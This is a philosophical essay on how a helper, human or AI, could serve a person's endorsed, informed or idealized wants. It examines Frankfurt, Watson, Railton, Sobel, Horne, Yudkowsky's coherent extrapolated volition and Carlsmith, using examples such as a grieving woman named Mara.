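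Watson distinguishes valuing from desiring. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face, yet see nothing good in doing it. A person's values are the ends and principles that they would state "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment" as defining a good and defensible life. In Watson's view, people usually first ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, and only then want to be moved by the desire to pursue it. Values have authority because they make up the standpoint from which people judge everything else. People can reject some of their values, but only on the basis of others, and if they rejected them all they would have no standpoint left.

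This better explains why the squash player's urge doesn't deserve a helper's support. It also suggests a more natural question, since people can answer "What do you think is worth doing?" more easily than "What do you want to want?" But people can endorse a want without judging its object worthwhile. A woman may spend an evening on a game that she considers a waste of time and have no wish to be any different, and a helper that took the game away would be a nuisance. Watson's cool moments also reintroduce a little idealization, and a helper that decides which moments count as cool can dismiss any answer it doesn't like.

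### Planted, shameful and missing endorsements

According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, someone acting on a desire implanted by hypnosis lacks free will in Frankfurt's sense. This is easy to accept if the subject dislikes the desire, but a hypnotist could also implant the endorsement. Frankfurt considers a willing addict whom someone else deliberately addicted, and says that both people may be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug. He also thinks one person can coherently be responsible for another's having free will. Frankfurt may be right about responsibility, but it is dangerous to use endorsement as a standard for help regardless of where the endorsement came from, because a helper able to edit minds could produce whatever endorsements it liked and then serve them.

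Lewis had a similar worry. He said his theory came "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different.

One repair is to ignore endorsements that someone else produced, but this rule would have to separate manipulation from upbringing, because parents, teachers and friends produced many of everyone's endorsements. That separation depends on how an endorsement arose, not on how firmly the person now holds it. A narrower rule that bars a helper from relying on endorsements it has caused is easier to defend. It would not help people whom others had already manipulated, or those who had learned to want little because little was available.

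Shame poses a related problem. Watson describes a man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and sees no reason to act on them. If this man asked a powerful helper to remove them, his request would pass both Frankfurt's test and Watson's. Watson separates values from attitudes that rest on upbringing alone. If someone raised to believe that divorce is wicked still feels guilty about it after she has stopped seeing any reason to stay married, her judgment counts rather than her guilt. But this distinction helps only people who have already come to disagree with their upbringing, and the man who blames the devil has not. *Values, Agency, and Welfare* (Raibley 2013) lists a similar objection to theories that base a person's welfare on what she strongly and stably identifies with, namely that her values may not match her physical and emotional needs.

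A defender of endorsed wants can accept all this and say that the man's standpoint is still his own. The helper can tell him what it knows about sexuality and can decline to do anything permanent. But if it acts on what he would think without the shame, it is no longer serving the wants he endorses.

Some people have no endorsed wants for a helper to serve. Frankfurt writes that an unresolved conflict among second-order desires may leave a person with no preference about which desire should move her, and that in severe cases she becomes a "helpless bystander" to her own will. Watson suspects that someone whose standpoint is badly enough split has no standpoint at all. Frankfurt counts all very young children as wantons, so the baby who might never grow up has no endorsed wants either. A helper can still meet these people's immediate needs and keep their options open, but it would be a mistake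 to treat their lack of a view as permission to choose one for them.

### Mara under both standards

Grief includes desires, such as longing to see the dead person again. So when Mara asks to lose her grief for her brother, she is expressing a second-order desire, and her shame about asking is an attitude one level higher. The regress is a practical problem as well as a philosophical one for anyone trying to help her.

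A helper serving her present wants could reasonably offer temporary relief first, because removing her grief would permanently alter her mind and she might refuse it next week. If she turned down the temporary relief and repeated her request, the helper would have little reason left not to remove the grief.

Suppose a woman mourning her brother asks a helper to relieve her grief, and is ashamed of asking. To serve her endorsed wants, the helper would do better to ask her what she thinks is worth doing than to count levels of desire. She might say that mourning him is right, and that she asked only because she couldn't face another night like the last one. Then the helper should help her through the nights and leave the grief alone. Or she might say that wanting relief is fine, and that she is ashamed only because her family taught her to be. Then her shame should not block her request. If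 she gives one answer one day and the other a few days later, she has no endorsed want yet, and the helper should do nothing it can't undo.

Whatever she answers, the helper acts on her present view rather than its own opinion about grief, and she can argue with it if it has misunderstood her. But she still doesn't know how grief like hers usually changes, and asking her what she endorses won't tell her. The question also wouldn't reveal that someone had spent the past month persuading her that mourning is weakness. She might then endorse her request without shame, which would give the helper less reason to hesitate.

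## What a better-informed or wiser self would want

Some philosophers have tried to allow for what people like Mara don't know by defining a person's good as what she would want if she knew enough. In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Henry Sidgwick considered defining a person's good as what she would desire now if she accurately foresaw the results of everything she could do and adequately imagined what they would be like.

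Sidgwick mentions imagination because people can know a fact without it affecting what they want. A smoker may recite the figures on lung cancer and still want a cigarette as much as ever. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a procedure for such cases that he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind, at moments when they could make a difference, without anyone praising or shaming her. Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive this treatment. A man who has dreaded dogs since one bit him in childhood might lose that dread by thinking about how rarely dogs bite, in which case Brandt would not call it rational.

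Brandt counted only the information available at the time. Don Loeb objected to such limits, as the writer Gwern reports in *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of the debate. If only the science of the day counted, a doctor's handwashing would not have been good for a woman giving birth in 1840, because its benefits were not yet established. Railton assumes full information instead.

### Railton's adviser

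Someone who knew everything would not need a map, a lesson or a second opinion, but the rest of us do. This is why Railton asks what the informed Lonnie would want if he were in the actual Lonnie's place. In the passage that *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes, he calls the actual person A and the adviser A+. A+ is the same person with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, and flawless reasoning about means to ends.

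Mara+ would know how Mara's grief would unfold under each choice Mara could make. She would not want to talk to other people who had lost a brother, since they could tell her nothing new, but she might very much want Mara to talk to them. This distinction between what she wants for herself and what she wants for Mara also answers a complaint in the forum post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, that people who already knew a film would not watch it, so knowing more would destroy what they want. A commenter replied that they might well advise someone to see a film they had enjoyed, without wanting to see it again.

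Railton's question to A+ is still hypothetical, which can distort the answer. Suppose A's strongest desire is never to become stupider than he was before, and he would rather die than let it happen. If A+ shares this desire, he will imagine being in A's condition as an enormous loss of intelligence and want to die, even though A has lost nothing. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* reports a suggestion from the philosopher Liz Harman to tie the desire to A's actual intelligence, so that A+ wants only to be no stupider than A. Another repair is to ask A+ what he wants on the assumption that he is A and always has been. Either seems to solve the problem, but a helper that modeled A+ without one of these repairs could conclude that a healthy man would be better off dead.

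The post also argues that the adviser may be unnecessary. If A+ keeps A's ultimate desires and only reasons better about how to satisfy them, a helper could look directly for whatever would satisfy those desires best, as in the case of Lonnie's milk. Railton told the post's author that learning can change ultimate desires too. But suppose that learning everything about snails made someone want to count blades of grass, for no intelligible reason. It is hard to see why this would make counting grass good for him. A commenter replied that people have little reason to expect their psychology to work like this, and that an informed person would know where the odd desire came from and might want to be rid of it.

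The man who hated his neighbor because of a false rumor has a reason to stop once he learns the truth, whereas in the snail case the facts learned are no reason to count grass. A helper could try to count only the changes in preference that new information gives a person reason to make, but it would need a standard for which facts are reasons for which changes, and full information does not supply one. Philosophers still dispute Railton's account, which treats a person's interests as natural facts that do not depend on anyone's opinion. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) is a recent criticism.

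### Comparing whole lives

Lonnie's adviser only has to know about milk and dehydration, but an adviser on how to live has to compare whole lives. Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this makes the approach unworkable. The adviser could learn about each life from reports, but some experiences reveal things that no report conveys. She could instead live each life in turn, but if she remembers the earlier lives, they will affect how she experiences the later ones. Village life, for example, would feel different to someone who remembered being a concert pianist. If she forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, she will have verdicts from people with different tastes, and those verdicts may conflict.

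Connie Rosati made a related argument in a 1995 paper that Norlin (1995) reviewed. Someone choosing between licorice and peach ice cream can try both without becoming a different person. But if she chooses between a life in close sympathy with other people and one of "resolute obtuseness", she also decides which of her sensibilities will develop and which will wither. To appreciate either life fully, she would already have to be a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so completely between them that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

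David Velleman, writing about Brandt in 1988, argued that people can vividly represent the same facts in words, pictures or figures, and that what they want may depend on which they use. The same problem arises for the patient who accepts an operation after hearing how many people survive it but refuses after hearing how many die. More facts would not help her unless there were one correct way to represent them.

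Norlin thought Rosati had shown that her adviser is hard to imagine, but not that such an adviser is impossible. He also pointed out that her arguments apply only if the adviser must know everything about a person's options. They would not apply to an account based on what the person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing, and he thought Rosati might accept such an account.

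In *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern rejects Sobel's assumption that the adviser must never err, because for any moral theory, one can construct situations in which a follower may go wrong. A commenter added that people can obviously judge some lives. If Alice spends her only day of life reading a good book and Bob spends his being beaten up by angry baboons, Alice has the better life. Gwern correctly replied that one easy case does not solve the general problem, but a helper does not need a complete ranking. Another commenter suggested calling two lives incomparable when equally well-informed advisers disagree about them, while still ranking others.

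These replies preserve much of what a helper would want from an adviser. Mara could learn whether grief like hers usually eases, and imagine it easing, without becoming someone else. But she must also decide whether to become a person who can no longer grieve for her brother, and that looks like Rosati's choice between sensibilities. A Mara who had lost her grief and a Mara who had kept it might each be unable to appreciate the other's life.

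### Advice from a stranger

Rosati also argued that people may not care what their advisers want for them. For example, a woman might freely point out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to grasp how this feels to the friends, and may then want her to stop. But if the woman has no empathy, the adviser's wish may not move her, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie because some imaginary self is obsessed with it. Norlin thought that only evidence about real people could show whether they would care what their advisers wanted.

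Some of the adviser's concerns would matter to the woman if someone explained them differently. For example, she may not mind hurting her friends but still want to keep them, so a helper can warn her that they are about to leave. Rosati's objection applies to advice that no explanation could connect to anything she cares about.

Rosati thought full-information accounts could not properly address what kind of person to be, because they identify a person with her current motivations, which may conflict with her ideals. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (1997), Beaulieu replies by treating personal ideals as part of a person's motivation. If the tactless woman would like to be kinder, her adviser would share that ideal, and the advice to be more considerate would not be entirely foreign to her. But Beaulieu's reply gives her no reason to follow the advice if she has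 no such ideal.

### Too many ideal selves

Even if people trusted their advisers, they might have too many of them. In *Too many cooks*, Horne (2022) points out that information both removes and adds options. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a man wants to drink from a glass he thinks contains gin, but would not want to if he knew it contained petrol. Information can also create new wants, since someone who has never heard of kiwi fruit might come to love it, and there are many things people have never heard of.

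Horne imagines Greenie, who wants health, good relationships and intellectual stimulation, and very strongly wants to protect the environment. With full information, she might be equally drawn to conservation work, marine biology and investment banking for green technology. She might also find that eco-terrorism offered her fulfilling friendships, interesting problems and an overwhelming sense of purpose. If one adviser finds all these lives equally attractive, Greenie has no way to choose between them. If each life has its own adviser, the terrorist will despise the conservationist's comfort and the conservationist will be horrified by the terrorist's violence, although both developed from Greenie's actual desires.

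Horne has two objections to the obvious remedy of favoring the ideal self most like the actual Greenie. Several ideal selves might be equally like her, and likeness is a strange test anyway, since doubt about whether their present desires are a good guide is why people idealize. Each ideal self is Greenie with full information and no errors of reasoning, so Horne does not think any of them is more Greenie than the rest.

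The ideal selves could also vote. Suppose there are five of them and three possible lives. Two rank terrorism first, biology second and banking third. Two rank them in the reverse order. The last ranks biology first, then banking, then terrorism. If each votes for a favorite, terrorism and banking tie with two votes each. Under the Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, biology gets 6 points, banking 5 and terrorism 4. This fits Horne's guess that such votes would tend to favor moderate options. Horne is fairly confident that some voting procedure could solve the technical problems, but worries that people could rarely work out the result and might not care about it if they did. A powerful AI could count the votes, but Greenie might still wonder why she should obey a compromise among people who want things for incompatible reasons.

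Horne's own solution is that Greenie should follow whichever ideal self her present self would choose if she could survey them all. That ideal self then acts as her trustee, pursuing her interests as it understands them instead of carrying out her present preferences. Horne trusts Greenie with the final choice, even though her ignorance was the reason for idealizing, because full information and coherent reasoning have already eliminated the bad options, so she can't choose wrongly. Horne assumes that idealization is needed, which David Enoch and Joe Carlsmith (in *On the limits of idealized values*) have both challenged.

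This solution leaves more authority with the actual person than a vote does. But Horne admits nobody could survey all their ideal selves. A helper would have to predict which one Greenie would pick, or show her a few and hope they were a fair sample.

### Coherent extrapolated volition, clause by clause

Railton and Horne write about what is good for one person. Yudkowsky wanted a goal for an AI that would act on behalf of everyone, and he thought the extrapolation should change more than people's information and reasoning. He proposed a goal that developers might choose, so his proposal is not a prediction of what an AI with its own goals would care about.

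Yudkowsky introduces the word "volition" with Fred, who asks for box A although the diamond he wants is in box B. A helper could tell Fred, open both boxes, hand him box B, quietly move the diamond to box A, or let him make the mistake so that he will choose more carefully in future. Yudkowsky offers several explanations of what is wrong with handing over box A. Fred would be disappointed, and he would later wish he had chosen box B. He wanted "the box containing the diamond", and he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. These explanations agree in Fred's case but may not in others. If a helper removed Mara's grief, she would be neither disappointed nor regretful, yet she might have asked for something else if she had known how grief changes.

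Coherent extrapolated volition is what humanity would wish for under certain conditions, such as if we *knew more*, as in Fred's case, or *thought faster*, which includes thinking smarter. For example, someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear after another week of thought.

The condition that we *were more the people we wished we were* goes further than Railton's adviser. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts other people. An AI that could examine Fred's mind finds that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalization. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing. He hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates no one, and his wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger even after he stopped believing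 in such beings. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that helping Fred does not include killing Steve.

A helper that served only the wants Fred endorses might have got this wrong, because Fred could sincerely say he wanted to act on his wish to kill. But the extrapolation starts from Fred's own hope to be rid of hatred. If he were proud of his hatred and had no such hope, the AI would have to rely on what he might come to think with more knowledge and time.

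Yudkowsky adds the condition that we *had grown up farther together*, because people develop by dealing with each other and he does not want to extrapolate someone who makes every decision alone. The AI acts *where the extrapolation converges* and leaves options open where the future depends on decisions people have not yet made. It also looks for *where our wishes cohere*. A strong, clear preference among 10 percent of people might outweigh a minor, confused one among 60 percent, so this is not a majority vote.

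The remaining clauses apply people's wishes to the procedure itself. *Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated* means the AI should count only the desires people would want it to count, so it checks whether Fred wants his hatred included before working out what he wants. *Interpreted as we wish that interpreted* allows the procedure to rewrite or replace itself.

### Spread, muddle and distance

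Yudkowsky names three things that can make an extrapolation less trustworthy. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when the most anyone can say is that Fred has a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred would not want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't get one. *Distance* is short for wishes a person would readily accept and long for ones he would find incomprehensible. It also depends on how firm the steps leading to the wish are. Fred's change of heart about Steve is at a medium distance, but Yudkowsky suspects that people who routinely modified their own minds would consider it as short as the step to the correct box.

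Distance and spread should weaken a command from our future selves faster than they weaken a warning. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If the extrapolation is wrong, following a command does more harm than heeding a warning, because a command steers everyone into a narrow range of futures, while a warning usually rules out only a narrow range.

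This reasoning resembles the case for giving a refusal more weight than a request, and it has a similar limit. Heeding a warning against destroying cheesecakes leaves people with plenty to do, but heeding one against all medical research would close off much of the future, so Yudkowsky's reasoning would not support giving it the same weight. When spread and muddle become too great, he wants the AI to stop guessing and instead leave the problem pending, ask a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down.

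The post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* questions whether there is anything definite to extrapolate. A hunter-gatherer who cares about hunting and becoming chief might, in other circumstances, have become a vegetarian mathematician, and the post argues that neither set of values is what he "really" wants. One commenter replied that if people's wants depend on their circumstances, the AI has to ask what principles they would use in each case, which is harder but not hopeless. Yudkowsky had already allowed that a person who studied for years might turn out in several ways, and that these possible selves would probably design different AIs. He calls such disagreement "spread", and under his rules the AI should leave the matter open.

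### A first step that may replace itself

Yudkowsky calls his proposal an *initial dynamic*, a starting procedure for finding out what procedure humanity would want instead. People might prefer another way of extrapolating, a constitution, or no AI of this kind at all. He thinks programmers have no special wisdom, so they should not build their own moral views permanently into the world. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement on a reference website, considers what would have happened if the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence. They might have told it to pursue glorious deaths in battle. To avoid dooming later generations, they would have needed to give it a question whose answer could go beyond their own beliefs.

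For the same reason, Yudkowsky wants to avoid starting with irreversible choices. He rejects an AI that gives each person their own extrapolated wish because separate individuals would have no process for changing the rules that divided them, whereas humanity acting together could later decide to let individuals go their own way. He also worries that, because a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult, an AI that extrapolated the infant alone might produce a very capable mind that never grew into a human one. Some forms of idealization could therefore keep a baby from growing up, as could a helper that serves the baby's present wants.

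The rules that favor warnings over commands conflict with the aim of easy revision. If replacing the initial dynamic, the procedure the programmers write first, required overwhelming agreement, humanity might be stuck with it. Yudkowsky noticed this while writing and decided that the rules belonged to a possible later arrangement for people to live under. The initial dynamic could include them only if they did not make it too hard to improve.

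A procedure that can replace itself could replace itself with something terrible. Yudkowsky considered appointing a Last Judge, chosen for broad-mindedness, who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But he was sure that something about even a very good future would horrify people today. Interracial marriage in the year 2000 would have shocked Americans from 1800, including most abolitionists. A judge might likewise block moral progress, but without one nobody would catch a real disaster. He left open whether a judge would be necessary. He thought that programmers could shut the process down before setting it irrevocably in motion, but that they must not adjust the result to suit themselves.

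### Whether extrapolation destroys agreement

The forum post *CEV* argues that the more an AI extrapolates people's values, the less people will agree. A Marxist, a libertarian, a utilitarian and a fundamentalist Christian may treat their neighbors in much the same way. They differ more about elections and charities, and most of all about how they would redesign the universe, where one person's ideal may be terrible for another. The post suggests that people draw on these far-reaching ideals when they imagine who they wish they were. It proposes finding out what humanity agrees on now and extrapolating only that.

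Yudkowsky expected extrapolation to reduce many disputes, because people often disagree out of ignorance, bad reasoning or impulses they would prefer not to have. He also thought that hateful wishes would cancel out when everyone's wishes were combined, since Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things. Loving wishes would reinforce each other, as those of Gandhi and Martin Luther King would, because both men loved everyone.

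A commenter defending the proposal thought the AI should work out how a religious believer would respond if he anticipated the same concrete consequences that the AI did, rather than model his angry reply to being told that God doesn't exist. This would leave less room for abstract ideology. The commenter conceded that the original proposal had not spelled this out, and was still unsure how to balance what people declare against their urges. Another commenter mocked the idea that extrapolation would bring people together, noting that anyone can easily suppose their opponents disagree only because they had a deprived upbringing or never learned the necessary mathematics.

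Arbital proposes that when people disagree, the AI should act only where they agree. If nearly everyone would want a superintelligence not to turn them into paperclips, but people would want different pizza toppings, it should prevent the paperclip outcome and not interfere with the choice of toppings. If the procedure found no agreement even about paperclips, developers should suspect that they had defined volition badly. This lets them reject a result because it looks wrong, so they could keep adjusting the definition until they liked the answer. Yudkowsky recognized this danger and allowed them about three attempts.

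People's extrapolated preferences seem most likely to agree on avoiding disaster. But people probably agree on much of that already, since hardly anyone wants humanity to be destroyed, and Christiano's ordinary helper could learn this by asking. Extrapolation would add more on what makes a future good, but that is where the disagreement described in *CEV* is most likely. It might still help with dangers that people don't yet recognize, such as a slow series of changes to their minds that they would later regret.

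### Minorities and spite

Yudkowsky saw a real possibility that a majority would misuse the procedure. If 80 percent of people turned out to be selfish after extrapolation, they might vote to give the other 20 percent no say. When a questioner wanted some rights to hold whatever the majority thought, Yudkowsky replied that an AI could learn of such rights only from humans who believe in them, and that writing them in himself would amount to taking over the world. He guessed that humanity would add a bill of rights, but that if he wrote one with ten rights, at least three would be wrong.

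Other designs give minorities more power, which can also be dangerous. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model of a parliament, delegates for different views bargain over what to do. As Yudkowsky explains in a note added to Arbital in 2023, Thomas Cederborg found a flaw in the original version, in which each delegate has an equal chance of becoming dictator if the bargaining fails. Suppose 1 percent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else. Count a heaven as +1 for the others, nothing at all as 0 and the hell as −100, and assume that any other dictator would create the heaven. The expected value of failed bargaining for the 99 percent is then

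0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

This is worse than nothing, so the 99 percent would do better to give up all the resources in exchange for a promise of no harm. Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to reject that starting point. He added that humans as they are now probably should not try to implement coherent extrapolated volition, even if they had a long time to deliberate. Arbital also recommends against making it the goal of a first advanced AI, and suggests building one for limited tasks first.

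### Extrapolating a friend

Yudkowsky's rule for a friend is much stricter than his plan for an AI. The friend should not extrapolate Fred's volition past what Fred would readily accept. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his disagreement is final, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests.

Under coherent extrapolated volition, Fred's protest would not have this force. Yudkowsky says that people who disagree with the result aren't obliged to change their minds, because the extrapolation has no moral authority and may be wrong. But he also guesses that the AI would hurt people by arguing with them or even showing its reasoning, since they ought to work out their own philosophies. Fred could therefore object without learning why the AI's model of him yields a different answer, so it would be hard for him to point out a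 mistake in the model.

Yudkowsky based his rule for friends on two concerns, that people extrapolate each other unreliably and that they are tempted to interfere. An AI might predict Fred far better than his friends can, but better prediction wouldn't remove the temptation, and an AI with goals of its own might have more to gain from interfering than a friend would. Fred has some protection from such an AI if it extrapolates him only a short distance, because it can tell him where the diamond is and he can open the box to check.

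## Whether choosing an idealization brings in the helper's judgment

Fred can check what a helper tells him about the diamond by opening the box. He can't so easily check the choice of how to extrapolate him, because someone has to make that choice before there is any result to look at. This leads to a charge against every helper that serves an idealized version of a person:

1. There are several ways to idealize a person.
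2. They can give different answers about what she wants.
3. She has not chosen among them.
4. So whoever chooses for her settles part of what she "really" wants.

Suppose Mara would wait if she learned the facts about grief. If she also vividly imagined the bad nights still to come, she would repeat her request. If she were more like the person she wants to be, she would want to bear the grief without help. A helper that chooses which of these versions of her to follow also decides whether she keeps her grief, even if it has no opinion about grief.

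The objection that choosing an idealization brings in the helper's judgment does not show that the helper chose badly or decided everything. It also fails when all the available idealizations agree, as they presumably do about Lonnie and the milk.

But even a rule that seems formal can give the helper a say. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) defends requiring people's preferences to be transitive: if someone prefers x to y and y to z, she should prefer x to z. It argues that an AI that copied a person's inconsistencies would imitate her lack of oversight instead of serving her interests. It describes a method in which the AI infers whatever transitivity implies after each answer, so that it need not ask about every pair. Now suppose a woman prefers the sea to the mountains, the mountains to the city, and the city to the sea. If the AI asks about sea and mountains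 and then about mountains and city, it will infer that she prefers the sea to the city and send her to the sea. If it asks about mountains and city and then about city and sea, it will send her to the mountains. If it asks about city and sea and then about sea and mountains, it will send her to the city. Her answers are sincere in every case, but where she goes depends on which pairs the AI asks about first.

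Developers face the same issue when they train an AI on human approval. *Justice After Identity* (2026) points out that such a system is aligned with the procedure for collecting approval, but not necessarily with justice. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which favors AI that supports human flourishing, asks who has standing to define flourishing when an AI resists what a user says she wants. It mentions individuals, communities, AI companies and democratic institutions, but leaves the question open.

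### Enoch's question and Sobel's answer

A helper could answer the charge if it had a good reason to prefer one idealization to the others. Subjectivists about well-being hold that things are good for a person because she wants them, and most add that only her idealized wants count. They seem to need a reason for preferring one idealization more than anyone else does, but David Enoch argued in *Why Idealize?* (2005) that they do not have a good one.

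In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) sets out Enoch's argument before replying to it. If you use a watch to learn the time, it makes sense to charge its battery, because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading somehow made it that time, any reading would be correct, and you would not have this reason to charge the battery. Likewise, it makes sense to inform and calm a person before consulting her wants if they are a way of detecting what is good for her. But subjectivists think her wants make things good for her, so they cannot say that idealizing makes her better at detecting what is good for her.

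Enoch thinks this leaves subjectivists with a dilemma. If they rely on people's actual wants, they get implausible results, such as that a woman would benefit from a miserable marriage to the high school sweetheart she longs for. Idealizing avoids these results, but Enoch does not think that is reason enough to idealize, because many theories could give the right answers. People ordinarily try to learn more before deciding what is good for them, but he thinks they do so because they implicitly believe there are independent facts about value to discover. He concedes that subjectivists who openly revise the ordinary idea of value are in a better position.

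Enoch was writing about what makes things good, but his argument also matters for helpers. Suppose a helper idealizes Mara because it believes informed people are better at detecting what is independently good for them. Then it is giving benefactor-defined care and using an improved Mara to detect what is good for her. If it doesn't believe this, it needs some other reason to act on the wants of a version of Mara who doesn't exist.

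Sobel thinks there is a reason to idealize that doesn't depend on the helper's view of what is good. When someone wants a thing only because she misunderstands it, her desire is in a sense for what she falsely imagines, not for the thing itself. He compares idealization to a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best. The testers might clean her palate between flavors, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order in case a trace of toothpaste spoils the first one. They could do this without any view about which flavor she should prefer. The test does track existing facts, but these are about what each flavor is like for her, not which flavor is good. Sobel adds that someone rigging a theory to give the answers they wanted would be unlikely to choose one whose results are so hard to work out.

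This is a good reason to correct Lonnie's mistake about milk and to tell Mara how grief usually changes, but it supports little beyond accurate understanding. Mara does not need a better character or decades of study to know what losing her grief would be like, so a helper would need another reason to add these. Even the ice cream test requires the testers to make a choice. They can make a person equally hungry for every flavor, but they still have to decide how hungry, and she may like lemon best when hungry and chocolate best after dinner.

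Sobel also admits that his reason loses its force if, as he argued in 1994, no adviser could accurately appreciate every life open to a person. Enoch responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. The philosopher Dale Dorsey thinks critics and defenders have both overlooked the different roles idealization can play. He argues that subjectivism itself requires idealizing people's attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose.

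### Procedures that favor no particular result

In *How to be a Subjectivist*, Sobel (2017) distinguishes substantive from procedural idealization. A substantive idealization requires the ideal person to want whatever is worth wanting, regardless of her own motives. A procedural one might require her wants to be coherent or based on accurate forecasts, but it does not directly rule out anything she might want. Giving every ideal self a love of Mozart would be substantive idealization. Letting Jim properly experience both Mozart and his television programs, then acting on whichever he preferred, would be procedural.

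The distinction rules out the most obvious way for a helper to impose its tastes. But as Sobel notes, a view that counted only what a person wants on Tuesdays while wearing a hat, or only what they want while on heroin, would still look procedural. He calls such procedures arbitrary because they don't plausibly reveal what the person really cares about. He also accepts that some people will not agree that his own method reveals their true concerns, and says they can be wrong about how to find those concerns.

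Perhaps they can, but this is where the charge applies. A helper that uses Sobel's method on someone who rejects it is substituting its own view of what counts as her real concerns, rather than its own view of what is good for her, and she may mind that just as much.

### Three ways to fix the procedure

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith considers three ways to choose an idealization: by a privileged standard that does not depend on the person's attitudes, by her actual attitudes toward ways of reflecting, or by the attitudes her idealized self would have.

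Carlsmith thinks the most compelling privileged standard is full information, but a being with full information would be very different from even a well-read human. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world is full of complex patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirror-like machines. Galaxy Joe says this is "kind of like happiness" but can't explain it any better, and thinks it probably isn't conscious. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe warns him that this would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may be seeing something precious that Carlsmith cannot, or he may have become an alien with human ancestry. If there is no truth about value apart from somebody's attitudes, it is hard to say what would make either description correct.

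Information can also change people without deceiving them. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic. An altruist who heard about it might consider it brainwashing, but after reading it she would think it had shown her a better view of life. A helper will conclude that she is really an egoist if it includes the novel in her idealization, and an altruist if it leaves the novel out. Carlsmith considers distrusting any influence that would have worked whatever its content. That test would not cover the novel, which works because of its content, but it would cover people's attachment to their hometowns, which forms almost regardless of what the towns are like and which few of us would call brainwashing.

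Full information also doesn't settle how a person should resolve conflicts among her values. One popular method is reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together. *Justice After Identity* suggests that language models could help by comparing principles, producing counterexamples and pointing out inconsistent judgments. But as Carlsmith observes, the method doesn't specify how much weight to give a simple principle against a strong intuition. If an AI carried out the whole process for Mara, it would have to choose that weight.

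Using the person's own attitudes toward reflection seems more respectful, but she may be as divided about how to reflect as she is about everything else. It is also unclear why her opinions about procedure should overrule her other wants. If a method she endorses would have her give up something she treasures, she might reasonably reject the method. Some people also endorse bad procedures. For example, a man might want to fix his beliefs early and never examine them again, so he would never learn that some are false. If the helper follows his procedure, the idealized version of him will keep those false beliefs, but to reject it the helper needs a standard that isn't his.

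The helper might then appeal to the procedure the person would choose if he were idealized, but this is circular until someone says how to idealize him. Carlsmith compares it to saying that the best voting procedure is the one that the best voting procedure would select. Requiring that the resulting person approve of the procedure doesn't help much, because brainwashing can pass that test. Anyone who could turn a person into a paperclip maximizer could probably also make her see the process as enlightenment.

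Carlsmith concludes that hypothetical selves are best thought of as advisers, and that no procedure makes any of them the final authority. He thinks people partly create their values by deciding which advisers to trust. He says he has not fully worked this out, but if he is right, the charge is stronger. A helper that picked Mara's idealization for her could be wrong about what she values, and part of the right answer would not exist until she made the choice herself.

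### What the helper still decides

Some defenders of idealization can accept that no procedure is privileged and still try to leave less to the helper's judgment. One suggestion, from the discussion of Soares's post, was that a helper that cares about others' preferences can also care about how they reflect. This works fairly well for people with settled habits. If Mara has always slept on large decisions and then talked them over with her aunt, the helper can model that instead of a philosophy seminar. But it still has to decide which of her habits are ways of reflecting and which are lapses. Carlsmith also worries that how someone would choose to reflect may depend on the weather or on which books she read first. If so, the helper would have to pick the conditions under which she makes that choice.

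A commenter on Carlsmith's essay proposed idealizing in "little baby steps", with the person at each step approving the next. The person might first rest, then learn some facts, then decide what kind of thinking to do next. Carlsmith thought this version was reasonable to defer to. The commenter admitted that the method loses much of its value once the most obvious problems are out of the way, and that even simple steps involve value judgments, because they can change the balance between a person's conflicting desires. The helper decides how large each step is, what comes first and how to describe it. Small steps also can't rule out Soares's case of creatures that endorse every change and end up somewhere they would have hated. A helper can forecast the outcome and show it to the person at the start, but then the process no longer relies only on her approval of each step.

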